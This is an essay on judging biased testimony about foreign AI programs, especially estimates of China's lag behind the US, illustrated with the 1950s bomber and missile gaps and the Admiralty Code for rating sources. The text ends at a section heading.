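# Weighing testimony from biased observers when assessing foreign AI programs

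## Who reports on foreign AI programs, and what they stand to gain

Governments want to know how capable other countries' artificial intelligence is, and much of what they hear comes from people with a stake in the answer. Officials describe their own country's program to foreigners, laboratories describe their competitors, chip makers describe their customers, and intelligence agencies brief the politicians who set their budgets. Such sources are biased observers, meaning that their interests or convictions make one kind of report more likely than another, whatever the truth. They are not necessarily dishonest. The same problem affected American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s.

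Observers today testify most often about how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, told a Harvard audience on October 5, 2026 that the American lead was "in the order of six months or so". Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on US technological competitiveness, spoke at the same event. He agreed that the United States was ahead but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Four days later, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who put the gap at "about two to three months".

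These are well-informed people. So is Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US-China AI competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and whose answer in July was "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". The remark appears in Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

### What exactly is the question?

"How far behind" is a question about capability, meaning what a program can do now or could do by a stated date. Capability may not show intent, which is what the people directing the program are trying to achieve with it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, describes an American strategy focused on building the most advanced models and a Chinese one that increasingly favors deploying cheap, "good enough" models across the economy and selling them abroad. If that is right, a Chinese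 lag of some months could result from a shortage of chips, or partly from a decision to use the chips for something else. An analyst who expects the lag to persist needs to know which explanation is correct.

A source can know a lot about an AI program's capabilities but little about the government's intentions for it. An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, knows what the company's latest model does but may have no idea what the Communist Party leadership wants from it.

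Any claim about capability needs a date. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models, not because it had become worse. Forecasts can also be mistaken for current assessments. The lag of up to nine months given in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was a gap that might open, but a hurried reader could easily take it for the existing one.

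A question about the size of the gap also needs a unit. Sullivan and Zhang both answered in months, but the same China Daily article included an estimate of "around 3 percent" for the difference in performance. Converting percentage points into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

Scope causes the most trouble, I think most analysts would agree, because speakers so often leave it out.

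Within days of Kimi K3's third place, the American and British government testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers only hacking ability. The model scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A model can be close behind its rivals overall and still be far behind at hacking. Both results concern a released model, so they do not carry over to stronger models that laboratories may be holding back, or to military systems, which do not appear in public rankings.

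Claims about chips need the same care. Sullivan said that China produces about four percent as many as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. By his figures, estimates of China's chip supply can differ about tenfold depending on whether they count the chips it can make or the chips it can use.

The right scope for an assessment depends on the decision it informs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people who want American companies to slow down for safety's sake should estimate the gap that would exist after a slowdown. Today's gap in months combines homegrown Chinese capability with capability derived from the United States, so they separate the two. The derived part includes capability gained through smuggled chips,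 espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Claims about intent also need a date, a unit and a scope. "China wants to lead in AI" is too vague to check. China's 2017 development plan is more specific, since it set the goal of becoming the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030. The analyst still has to decide what would count as "primary", whether China's leaders hold to the goal today, and whether companies share it.

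### The observers and their interests

The table is written from the point of view of an American analyst looking at China. For a Chinese analyst, OpenAI and Anthropic are the foreign laboratories, and Moonshot is the rival commenting on them.

| Observer | What it can see | Answer that would benefit it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | Its own plans, budgets and secret programs | Strength, to impress citizens and buyers; modesty, to avoid new trade controls |
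| Foreign laboratories | Their own models, chips and staff | Parity, to win customers; a chip shortage, to win state help or excuse a delay |
| Rival laboratories | Their own unreleased models; attempts to copy them | A clear lead, for customers; a closing gap, for legislators |
| Chip sellers | Orders, deliveries, what buyers tell them | Little smuggling; export controls that backfire |
| Investors, and the banks and research firms that serve them | Company accounts, private briefings, supply chains | Whatever raises the value of what they hold or sell |
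| The analyst's own armed services and agencies | Intercepts, satellite images, informants | A threat large enough to justify their budgets |
| Government evaluators | Results of tests on models they can run | Findings that suit their government's policy or show a need for more testing |
| Think tanks | Publications, interviews, public data | A contest that makes their subject urgent |
| Visitors | What their hosts show them | A striking story; another invitation |
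| Former employees | Their old team, up to the day they left | Their own importance; the goodwill of a new employer or host country |

Several of these observers have conflicting interests, and which one shapes their claims often depends on the audience. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has a strong commercial reason to present its products as far ahead. It also wants Washington to tighten controls on chips for Chinese laboratories and to disrupt distillation, and its scenarios for 2028 tie the American lead to those measures. That argument is more persuasive if the time to secure the lead seems to be running out. Demis Hassabis, who heads the American-owned Google DeepMind, said in January that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). It is hard to say which of a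 laboratory's interests, if any, such a remark serves.

Chinese companies have similar incentives. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned in November of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans under new American chip rules. Admitting weakness is awkward for a company that sells AI, but it prepares shareholders for bad news and strengthens the case for state support.

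Two sources with commercial interests have given very different accounts of chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that chips were leaking into China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its findings to subscribers, says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electric power ended up there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in a paid newsletter, repeats that figure. Nvidia gains if the number is small. A research firm gains from having a number that nobody else has, which gives it less reason to favor a high or low number but some reason to sound more certain than its data allow.

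Security agencies on both sides benefit from alarm about foreign AI. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article that named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Chen may well be right, but his ministry's job is to counter foreign threats, so it would have reason to stress the danger even if it were smaller.

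### Four things that people call bias

Lying is the most obvious form of biased testimony and usually the hardest to prove. In March 2025, Jensen Huang reportedly told Congress that there was no evidence of Nvidia chips being diverted to China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang accepted under oath on December 1, 2026, that some had been (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). The earlier denial was therefore wrong, and some evidence was already public when he made it, because Singaporean authorities had arrested several people on suspicion of such smuggling earlier that month.

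But a statement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was false, and Huang's defense is that Nvidia did not know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government had told the company. At a House hearing, Huang answered most questions with some version of "I do not recall" or "I don't know" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, 2026). Representative Brian Mast, a Republican committee chair, said that if those answers were truthful, they amounted to "willful blindness" (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). An analyst who only wants to know how many chips China has does not need to decide whether Huang lied or never looked, because the old denials were poor evidence about smuggling in either case.

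Selective reporting can mislead without any false statement. A speaker who wants to alarm Congress can truthfully cite Kimi K3's third place in July, and one who wants to reassure it can truthfully cite the hacking scores from the same month. Withholding information can also mislead. JPMorganChase argues that neither government, nor the companies under it, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so the state of the competition stays hidden until some event exposes it. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model showed in January 2025 that the gap was much narrower than many had expected.

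That seems right about surprises but too sweeping about incentives, since people disclose things when it helps them and sometimes when it does not. Tencent and Alibaba disclosed constraints. In the China Daily article, under a headline about China catching up, Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, pointed to weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use.

Observers with sincere convictions report honestly but may have misjudged. JPMorganChase describes an assumption in some American circles that China can imitate but not innovate. Someone who holds it will, in good faith, read each new Chinese model as a copy. Sullivan, who served in the administration that restricted exports of advanced chips to China, credits the American lead largely to access to those chips. This view could reflect the policy's success or Sullivan's attachment to it, and Sullivan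 may be no better placed than anyone else to tell which. People can also hold strong convictions with almost no facts. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, concedes that much about the affair is still unknown but concludes from it anyway that the United States should accelerate.

Finally, the choice of who gets heard can mislead an audience even when every speaker is honest and correct about their own evidence. Suppose twenty analysts sincerely estimate the gap, one at each whole number of months from one to twenty, for an average of ten and a half. A conference organizer who wants a lively panel invites the three with the shortest estimates, and the audience hears an average of two. Questioning the panelists' motives will not uncover the distortion, because it comes from the organizer's choice of whom to invite. Newspapers make such choices daily,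 and some have owners with an interest in the subject. Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" after new releases by Moonshot and Alibaba, and the article disclosed that Alibaba owns the paper.

### Why the analyst cannot simply discard biased sources

A few terms help pinpoint what is wrong with a source. Source reliability is how far an analyst can trust a source in general, based on its record, competence and motives. Information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true, based on its content and other evidence. Access is what the source could observe firsthand. The prior is the probability the analyst gives a claim before considering the new report. Sources also have priors, which are what they believed before they looked.

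Huang's testimony on December 1 shows how reliability, access, credibility and the prior differ. He was questioned behind closed doors, and the first accounts came from lawmakers. Meeks, a Democrat, had a political interest in embarrassing a White House that had backed Huang, which makes him less reliable on this subject. His access was good, since he could report on the session itself. His report was also highly credible, because a leading Republican also said that Huang had "recanted". Anyone who had followed the smuggling arrests would already have had a prior that some chips had very likely reached China. The admission could therefore add little on that point, though it did change how one should judge Nvidia's earlier assurances.

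Ignoring a compromised source altogether would be a mistake, because an analyst can check some of its claims independently. In November, after reports that Huang had had an affair with a woman whom US intelligence officials suspect of spying for China, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that everything Huang had been pitching in public had "gone out the window", in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026). In his prepared statement for Congress, Huang denied believing that the woman was a Chinese intelligence asset or that confidential information had passed to her. Thorbecke's verdict is a fair enough description of Huang's standing in public debate, but it would be a poor rule for weighing evidence. Huang has also argued that shutting American suppliers out of China could help the Chinese chip maker Huawei gain scale, and an analyst can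 examine that claim against Huawei's production and sales without trusting him. Ignoring everything he says would also mean discarding the admission about smuggling.

Excluding every source with a stake in the outcome would remove everyone in the table above, including Sullivan, Bajraktari and Zhang, the laboratories, the chip sellers and the intelligence agencies. It would also exclude government evaluators, since they work for governments that have policies on Chinese AI. Only test results that anyone can reproduce on released models would remain, and analysts can learn little from those about unreleased models, less about military systems and almost nothing about intent. The analyst still wouldn't be neutral, because discarding a report leaves their prior beliefs unchanged, and those came largely from earlier reports by the same kinds of people.

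There is sometimes good reason to dismiss a biased source's statement. If the source would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the statement is no evidence either way. A chip seller's routine assurance that its customers follow the rules may come close to that. But this judgment applies only to one statement, from one source, on one question, and reaching it requires comparing how probable the statement would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

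## How the bomber gap and the missile gap arose and were disproved

Twice in the 1950s, American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in weapons that could carry nuclear bombs between continents. The bomber gap was about long-range aircraft and lasted from about 1955 to 1958. The missile gap followed immediately and lasted until September 1961. Both beliefs were false. The US government has since declassified most of the estimates, and later analysis established how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had, so anyone can now check how accurate each observer was. Nobody can yet do this for claims about foreign AI programs.

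### Ten aircraft over Moscow

On May Day 1954, one new four-engined jet bomber flew in the parade over Moscow. Western analysts first called it the Type 37 and later the Bison, and thought it roughly comparable to the American B-52. During rehearsals for the 1955 parade, Western observers saw as many as ten of them in the air at once. *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council dated April 27, shows how American officials interpreted this.

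Until then, analysts had assumed that series production would begin in the third quarter of 1955 and that about 50 of the bombers would be in service by mid-1957. The US Air Force now made a new estimate based on the ten aircraft seen. It reasoned that if ten could fly together, at least seventeen must exist, presumably because some of any fleet is always under repair. For seventeen to exist by April 1955, production must have begun in August 1954. A production line started then would have built 55 bombers by the end of 1955. By the end of 1957 it would be making thirteen a month, and the total would be 247, about 25 times the number anyone had seen.

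The first step, from ten aircraft to seventeen, is the weak one because it treats the ten as a sample of a working fleet, and a parade is unlikely to provide a fair one. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an introduction to a collection of the declassified estimates, the ten aircraft displayed in 1955 were probably all the Soviets had built by then.

Many accounts blame a Soviet trick instead. In *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a 2011 JFK Library panel, Timothy Naftali, a historian of the period, said that the Soviets repeatedly flew the same bombers past at the 1955 air show, on a loop too long for the watching attachés to follow. The CIA introduction is more cautious, saying that people "subsequently attributed" the scare to this deception. According to the introduction, the same ten aircraft "appear" to have passed the stand in different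 formations, which suggested at least 20 in service and perhaps 40 in all. It is inconsistent about whether the crucial display was the May Day parade or the summer air show.

The April briefing is the better evidence because officials wrote it before either event. By then the Air Force had already extrapolated from ten bombers to 247. The ten were flying at the same time, so they could not have been a smaller number of planes passing repeatedly. A repeated fly-past may well have happened later and added to the alarm, but it did not start it.

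### From sightings to requirements

By the following spring, the projections were based less on sightings than on assumptions about what the Soviets must want. In March 1956 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), an agreed written judgment in which an agency may record dissent. The estimate, CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears (propeller-driven heavy bombers). It projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, more than nine times the combined total in 1956.

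Because current evidence was incomplete and "sometimes even fragmentary", the drafters relied partly on their judgment of how Soviet leaders would see their own needs. They reasoned that those leaders would consider it mandatory to strengthen their ability to strike American nuclear forces, and would put a substantial effort into long-range bombers because missiles would not be ready in time to do the main job. The drafters conceded that Moscow might choose to concentrate on missiles instead, which is more or less what it did, and they would not say "with confidence" that the projected force would exist. These warnings were fair, but the drafters still gave a figure of 700 bombers.

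In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, blames the overestimates of Soviet bombers on thin information and mistaken assumptions about Soviet requirements. The estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, he writes, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. The tanker forecasts were further off. American bombers relied on refueling in flight, so analysts assumed that Soviet bombers would too. In 1954, when the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refueling, they expected it to have 850 tankers by 1959, but it ended up with about 70.

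### The U-2 flights of 1956

The U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, made its first flights over Soviet territory in July 1956. The Air Force was then claiming that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. According to the agency's own history of the aircraft, CIA (1992), that month's flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. Because of the pictures, the White House turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52s to "catch up".

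The declassified history contradicts a popular story in which the U-2 widened the bomber gap. In that story, a U-2 photographed some thirty Bisons on one airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases. The history deserves more weight because it draws on the mission records. But it was produced by the agency that ran the U-2, and its claim that the photo-interpreters had written "finis" to the bomber controversy by the end of August 1956 is too generous.

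CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), a special estimate the agencies issued that January, projected 500 Bison and 300 Bear bombers by mid-1960, more than the previous projection. Yet the agencies' own count of Bisons in service was about 40 in January 1956 and still 40 that October.

Army intelligence pointed out in a dissent that the Soviets would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to reach 500, while the evidence showed two or three, a rate that had stayed about the same for some time. The Army wanted a range of 180 to 500, with the lower figure assuming that production continued at that rate. Even 180 was too high, since the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

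The projection went up even after the photographs had come in, partly because of secrecy. The CIA's security office restricted the pictures to people in designated posts and kept U-2 information out of the agency's publications, so many of the analysts who most needed it never saw it. Analysts also continued to reason from what they thought the Soviets would require, because photographs of empty airfields in 1956 could not refute a belief about what the Soviets would want in 1960. In May 1957, the agency's staff still expected bomber production to surge. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, written that month, accepted lower figures based on deliveries that analysts had observed, but noted inconclusive signs that Bison production was "at last increasing".

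The expected Soviet bomber buildup never came, and the estimates fell. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by a White House aide who was the president's son, compares two estimates of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1959. The November 1957 estimate was 250 to 450, and the December 1958 estimate was 100 to 150. Garthoff credits the change to detailed CIA work on Soviet aircraft factories, along with the U-2 pictures and other technical intelligence.

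In November 1956 the CIA began giving out lower Bison production figures but could not say where they came from. Some members of Congress, who knew nothing of the U-2, suggested that either the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money or the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Their suspicion was reasonable, because an honest correction based on secret evidence is hard to tell from a dishonest one.

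### From bombers to missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Garthoff notes that from 1954 to early 1957 American analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to correct. In December 1957, in what he calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

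The evidence had disproved the bomber forecast, but the timing made it easy for people who still believed in a Soviet drive for superiority to apply that belief to missiles. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of American nuclear strategy, told the JFK Library panel that analysts puzzled by the missing bombers could now explain their absence by saying that Moscow had skipped them to build missiles. Even the figure of 500 stayed the same, he said.

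There was real evidence too, since the Soviets had a working ICBM, the SS-6, and kept testing it. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of mass production. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a classified history written later by two CIA officers, Parkinson and Potter, describes how the agencies turned this information into numbers. In their estimate of February 1960, NIE 11-8-59, the agencies counted launchers, since a missile can't be fired without one. They assumed that one factory was making ICBMs for the low end of their range, and two for the high end. Army and Navy intelligence chose the low end. The Air Force agreed with the high end up to mid-1961 and forecast a much faster buildup after that.

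In the next estimate, from August 1960, the agencies could not agree on a single range, so they printed their rival forecasts side by side. The table compares the agencies' forecasts with the figures that later analysis established. Most of the numbers come from Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from a CIA memorandum of May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

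| Estimate | Forecast for | Army and Navy | CIA or main text | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | mid-1961 | low end of range | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| NIE 11-8-59 | mid-1963 | low end of range | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (August 1960) | mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| NIE 11-8-60 | mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | mid-1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
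| NIE 11-8-61 | mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

Even the lowest 1960 forecast of the Soviet ICBM force was too high, by a factor of twelve for mid-1961 and a factor of two for mid-1963. The Army and Navy did not get the current number right until June 1961, when they estimated "a few".

The February 1960 estimate was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961, sixteen months away, but only about four or five times too high for mid-1963. The near-term error was larger because the Soviet leadership decided to deploy only a handful of SS-6 missiles and wait for a better design. The SS-6 was a good space rocket, but it was huge and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Every launcher therefore needed an enormous amount of support equipment, which made the missile a poor weapon. Continued testing was the best evidence the analysts had, and it led them to expect wide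 deployment. They were wrong more about when the Soviet force would grow than about whether it would. The Air Force forecast 1,450 ICBMs for mid-1966, and the Soviets reached that number in 1971.

### Estimates and budgets

The forecasts matched the agencies' budget interests. The Air Force flew the bombers and was building America's ICBMs, so it could cite a large Soviet force to argue for its own expansion, and its estimates were the highest. The Army had no long-range nuclear weapons to buy. The Navy was about to get a missile-carrying submarine, but Kaplan says that many of its officers still resented the nuclear bomber because it had been funded instead of the Navy's big aircraft carrier years before. Both services had reason to want Congress to limit spending on Air Force missiles, and both gave low estimates. The CIA, which had no weapons to buy, gave estimates in between. Parkinson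 and Potter write that the many dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

At the JFK Library panel, the historian John Prados said that Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had written many of the estimates, had a different explanation. Stoertz thought that the Army and Navy, as the older services, simply took a more mature view. Kaplan called that "kind of nonsense". Prados also pointed out that the CIA had its own interest, since it was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the services regarded as theirs.

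Kaplan is more convincing on the services than Stoertz, but budgets cannot fully explain the high forecasts. State Department intelligence bought no missiles, yet its forecasts were nearly as high as the Air Force's. The Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky had no service budget to protect either. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* reports that he accepted a 1958 estimate's forecast of 500 Soviet missiles for 1961–62, but thought its figure of ten for 1959 was too low and expected something closer to 100. Most people in the government believed that the Soviets wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a first strike, and a service's interests help explain how far it went beyond that shared belief.

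The agencies also differed least where they had the most evidence. In August 1960 most of them agreed that the Soviets had "a few—say 10" ICBMs in place, but their forecasts ranged from 50 to 200 for the following summer and from 200 to 700 for mid-1963. The further ahead the agencies looked, the less the evidence constrained them, which left more room for other influences, including their own interests.

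Kaplan mentions in passing that hardly anyone took the low Army and Navy figures seriously, because people assumed that those services had self-interested motives. Both services did have such motives, and so did the Air Force. But the low figures were the closest to the truth, and officials who dismissed them as biased made their own estimates worse. The Army's 1957 dissent on the Bison had been similarly dismissed, although the Army gave its reasons and anyone with access to the production reports could have checked them.

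### Why photographs settled it

CIA analysts had a good argument against a large Soviet missile program as early as 1960. They knew from American contractors how much work it took to deploy ICBMs. By that standard, a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and nobody could find signs of them. Yet that August the CIA backed a forecast of 400 launchers for mid-1963.

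The argument did not prevail because the U-2 had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, and the missiles could be in the rest. Air Force intelligence held that the collectors were missing the evidence, and a search of about 95 suspected launch sites could not disprove this. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which was due to photograph two of the most suspicious places, and the overflights ended.

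Satellites took over from the U-2 within months. Corona, a secret American satellite program, returned its first usable pictures in August 1960. They were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In December a second successful mission photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk, in the north of European Russia.

The more of the suitable terrain the cameras had covered, the harder it was to explain away empty photographs. Suppose the Soviets had built twenty launch complexes and scattered them at random over that terrain. Cameras that had covered a tenth of it would miss all twenty about 12 percent of the time, so someone who believed in the complexes could still dismiss the empty photographs. If the cameras had covered half, the chance of missing all twenty would be about one in a million. Real sites are not scattered at random, and interpreters overlook things, so the true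 odds would be less extreme. But with enough coverage, it would no longer be plausible to reply that the missiles must be somewhere else, and reasoning about Soviet goals could not have reduced the coverage needed.

In June 1961 analysts had photographs of Plesetsk but still could not tell whether they lacked evidence of Soviet ICBM deployment because their coverage was limited or because there was little to find. Over the summer, better photographs revealed two more ICBM complexes, both for a newer missile. A panel of outside experts reviewed all the evidence in early September and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads. On September 21 a new estimate, from which the Air Force dissented, put the force at 10 to 25 launchers and projected little growth in the coming months.

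Other evidence supported the photographs. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had already said that the ICBM force barely existed. The failures and tests of newer missiles suggested that the Soviets were moving on from the SS-6, which would explain a long pause in SS-6 testing that the agencies had read in opposite ways. But one spy could be wrong or a plant, and people had been arguing over the tests for years. The photographs let everyone examine the same evidence, including people who did not trust one another.

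Even the corrected estimate was too high, since the true figure that summer was four. But the estimate was close enough to change the policy question, because 25 missiles could not disarm the United States. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview published by the CIA, that there had been a missile gap, but in America's favor. They trace the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead to Soviet secrecy and deceptive announcements, limited intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests. Kaplan told the panel that by about March 1961 the people in charge understood that there was no gap, but that the United States then set about building 1,000 ICBMs anyway.

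### The weapons that analysts underestimated

The intelligence agencies that overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles also badly underestimated other Soviet weapons in the same years, often in the same documents. Readers therefore can't correct the agencies' estimates by dividing every figure by four or five.

The Badger was a Soviet jet medium bomber that could strike Europe and Asia but could reach the United States only on a one-way flight. From 1954 to early 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies expected the number of Soviet jet medium bombers to level off at about 700. Garthoff reports that the Soviets had more than twice that many by 1960.

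In the January 1957 estimate, analysts had a fair idea of how fast the Soviets were producing bombers, but they overrode it with assumptions about how many the Soviets needed. The count of Badgers in the long-range force had risen from 310 to 585 in nine months, or about 30 a month. At that rate, the force would reach the size they guessed the Soviets needed by the middle of the year, so they expected the growth to stop then. Bison production was slow, but they expected it to speed up because they had decided that the Soviets needed 500. Extrapolating from the production rates would have been more accurate for both aircraft.

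Medium-range missiles followed the same pattern. Throughout 1960 the estimates put the Soviet "requirement" at 250 launchers for missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. Construction went past that, and the forecast chased it:

| Estimate issued | Expected peak, medium- and intermediate-range launchers |
|---|---|
| February and December 1960 | 250 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 |
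| July 1962 | 550–650 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 |
| Actual peak, 1964 | 709 |

The September 1961 row comes from the estimate that ended the missile gap. In it, the agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet intercontinental force to 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high, but forecast a regional force little more than half the size of the one the Soviets later built. A reader who had learned from the missile gap to discount every figure would have lowered the regional forecast too, making it less accurate.

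Garthoff attributes these underestimates mainly to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign government reasons as one's own would, rather than to missing information. Americans worried about weapons that could cross the ocean, so they assumed the Soviets would build those first, and they called the European and Asian targets "peripheral". Soviet planners, who had American bombers and missiles stationed close to their borders, did not see those targets as peripheral. As late as 1963, an estimate admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for the buildup. Budget interests do not explain this error well, because the Air Force could have used a thousand extra Soviet bombers, even medium ones, to argue for funding in an appropriations hearing.

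American intelligence agencies made other errors in both directions. Soviet military manpower reached nearly six million in 1952–53, while American estimates in those years stayed between 4 and 4.5 million. The agencies overestimated it later in the decade. They also expected Soviet aircraft carriers that did not appear, and they underestimated the growth of Soviet military spending. The analysts may have overestimated the weapons Americans would have built in Moscow's place and underestimated the others, which would be a better rule of thumb than "the threat is always inflated." It is still only a tendency, drawn from one rivalry over about fifteen years.

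### How far the analogy with AI goes

Parts of this history apply directly to AI. Like a parade, the release of an AI model is a display that the foreign side controls. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a strong model, an American analyst may assume that it has a stronger one in reserve, because American laboratories do. This is the same kind of inference as the step from ten bombers to seventeen. It may be right, but the laboratory may also have released its best model.

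The problem of assuming a rival's requirements also applies to AI. Most American comparisons focus on who has the most capable model, which is the contest the leading American companies have chosen. If China is putting wide deployment first, as JPMorganChase believes, then analysts who watch only the top of the rankings could repeat the mistake made over the Badgers, by measuring the part of the program that matters most to Americans and neglecting the part where China is putting its effort. And if an American agency learned from a secret source that the gap was wider or narrower than people thought, it would have the same trouble persuading a suspicious Congress that the CIA had in 1956.

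The analogy fails because AI models can't be counted the way missiles can. A launcher fires one missile at a time, and a second launcher takes about as much concrete, steel and labor as the first. A trained AI model is a file, so someone who steals it has it the same day and can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A country could therefore close a gap of many months overnight, with no construction for a satellite to photograph. And while four hundred launchers were roughly twice the threat of two hundred, running twice as many copies of a weak model does not turn it into a strong one.

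The comparison with launchers works better for data centers and power stations, which are visible from above. But these are inputs to an AI program. Two laboratories with the same number of chips can produce models of very different quality, and a Chinese company can rent chips in another country, whereas the Soviet Union could not rent launchers. The missile gap also had no equivalent of the tenfold difference, by Sullivan's figures, between the chips China can make and those it can use.

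Today's analysts have one large advantage over those in Washington in 1956, who could not test the Soviet Bison bomber themselves. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, so American evaluators can measure what these models do without relying on the developer or on an interested agency such as the Air Force.

However, a ranking of AI models can go out of date within about two months, as Kimi K3 showed. In September 1961, the agencies could say with some confidence that the Soviet missile force would not grow much in the months ahead, because launch sites take a long time to build.

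## Rating a source

In 1960, most officials in Washington ignored the Army's and Navy's missile forecasts because they distrusted the two services' motives. They judged the information by its source, even though it was better than anyone else's. Intelligence services have a system for rating the source and the information separately. It is called the Admiralty Code, after the British naval department whose intelligence staff devised it during the Second World War.

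### Two grades for every report

The code gives each report a letter for source reliability and a number for information credibility. The definitions below condense a 2003 NATO standard, as worded by Dragos in *STANAG 2511*.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by a source that is certainly independent |
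| B | Usually reliable: successful before, some doubt remains | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports support it, but may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but fits the target's known behavior |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behavior |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behavior |
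| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

A probably true report from a usually reliable source is therefore a B2. Under the standard, raters consider the two grades "independently of each other", so a reliable source can get a high grade for a report that gets a low one, and vice versa. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory has passed on accurate information for years and now reports that the laboratory has matched the best American model with a hundredth of the chips. The engineer deserves an A, but the report contradicts everything else the analyst knows about how many chips training takes, so it gets a 5. If a broker who has repeatedly invented stories about smuggled chips reports a seizure at a port and customs records confirm it, the report is an E1. Representative Meeks's account of Huang's closed-door testimony was a milder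 case, since Meeks had a partisan interest but a leading Republican backed him up.

Judging the grades independently means using different evidence for each. The grades should still be correlated across many reports, because good sources send more true reports than bad ones do.

### How people use the code

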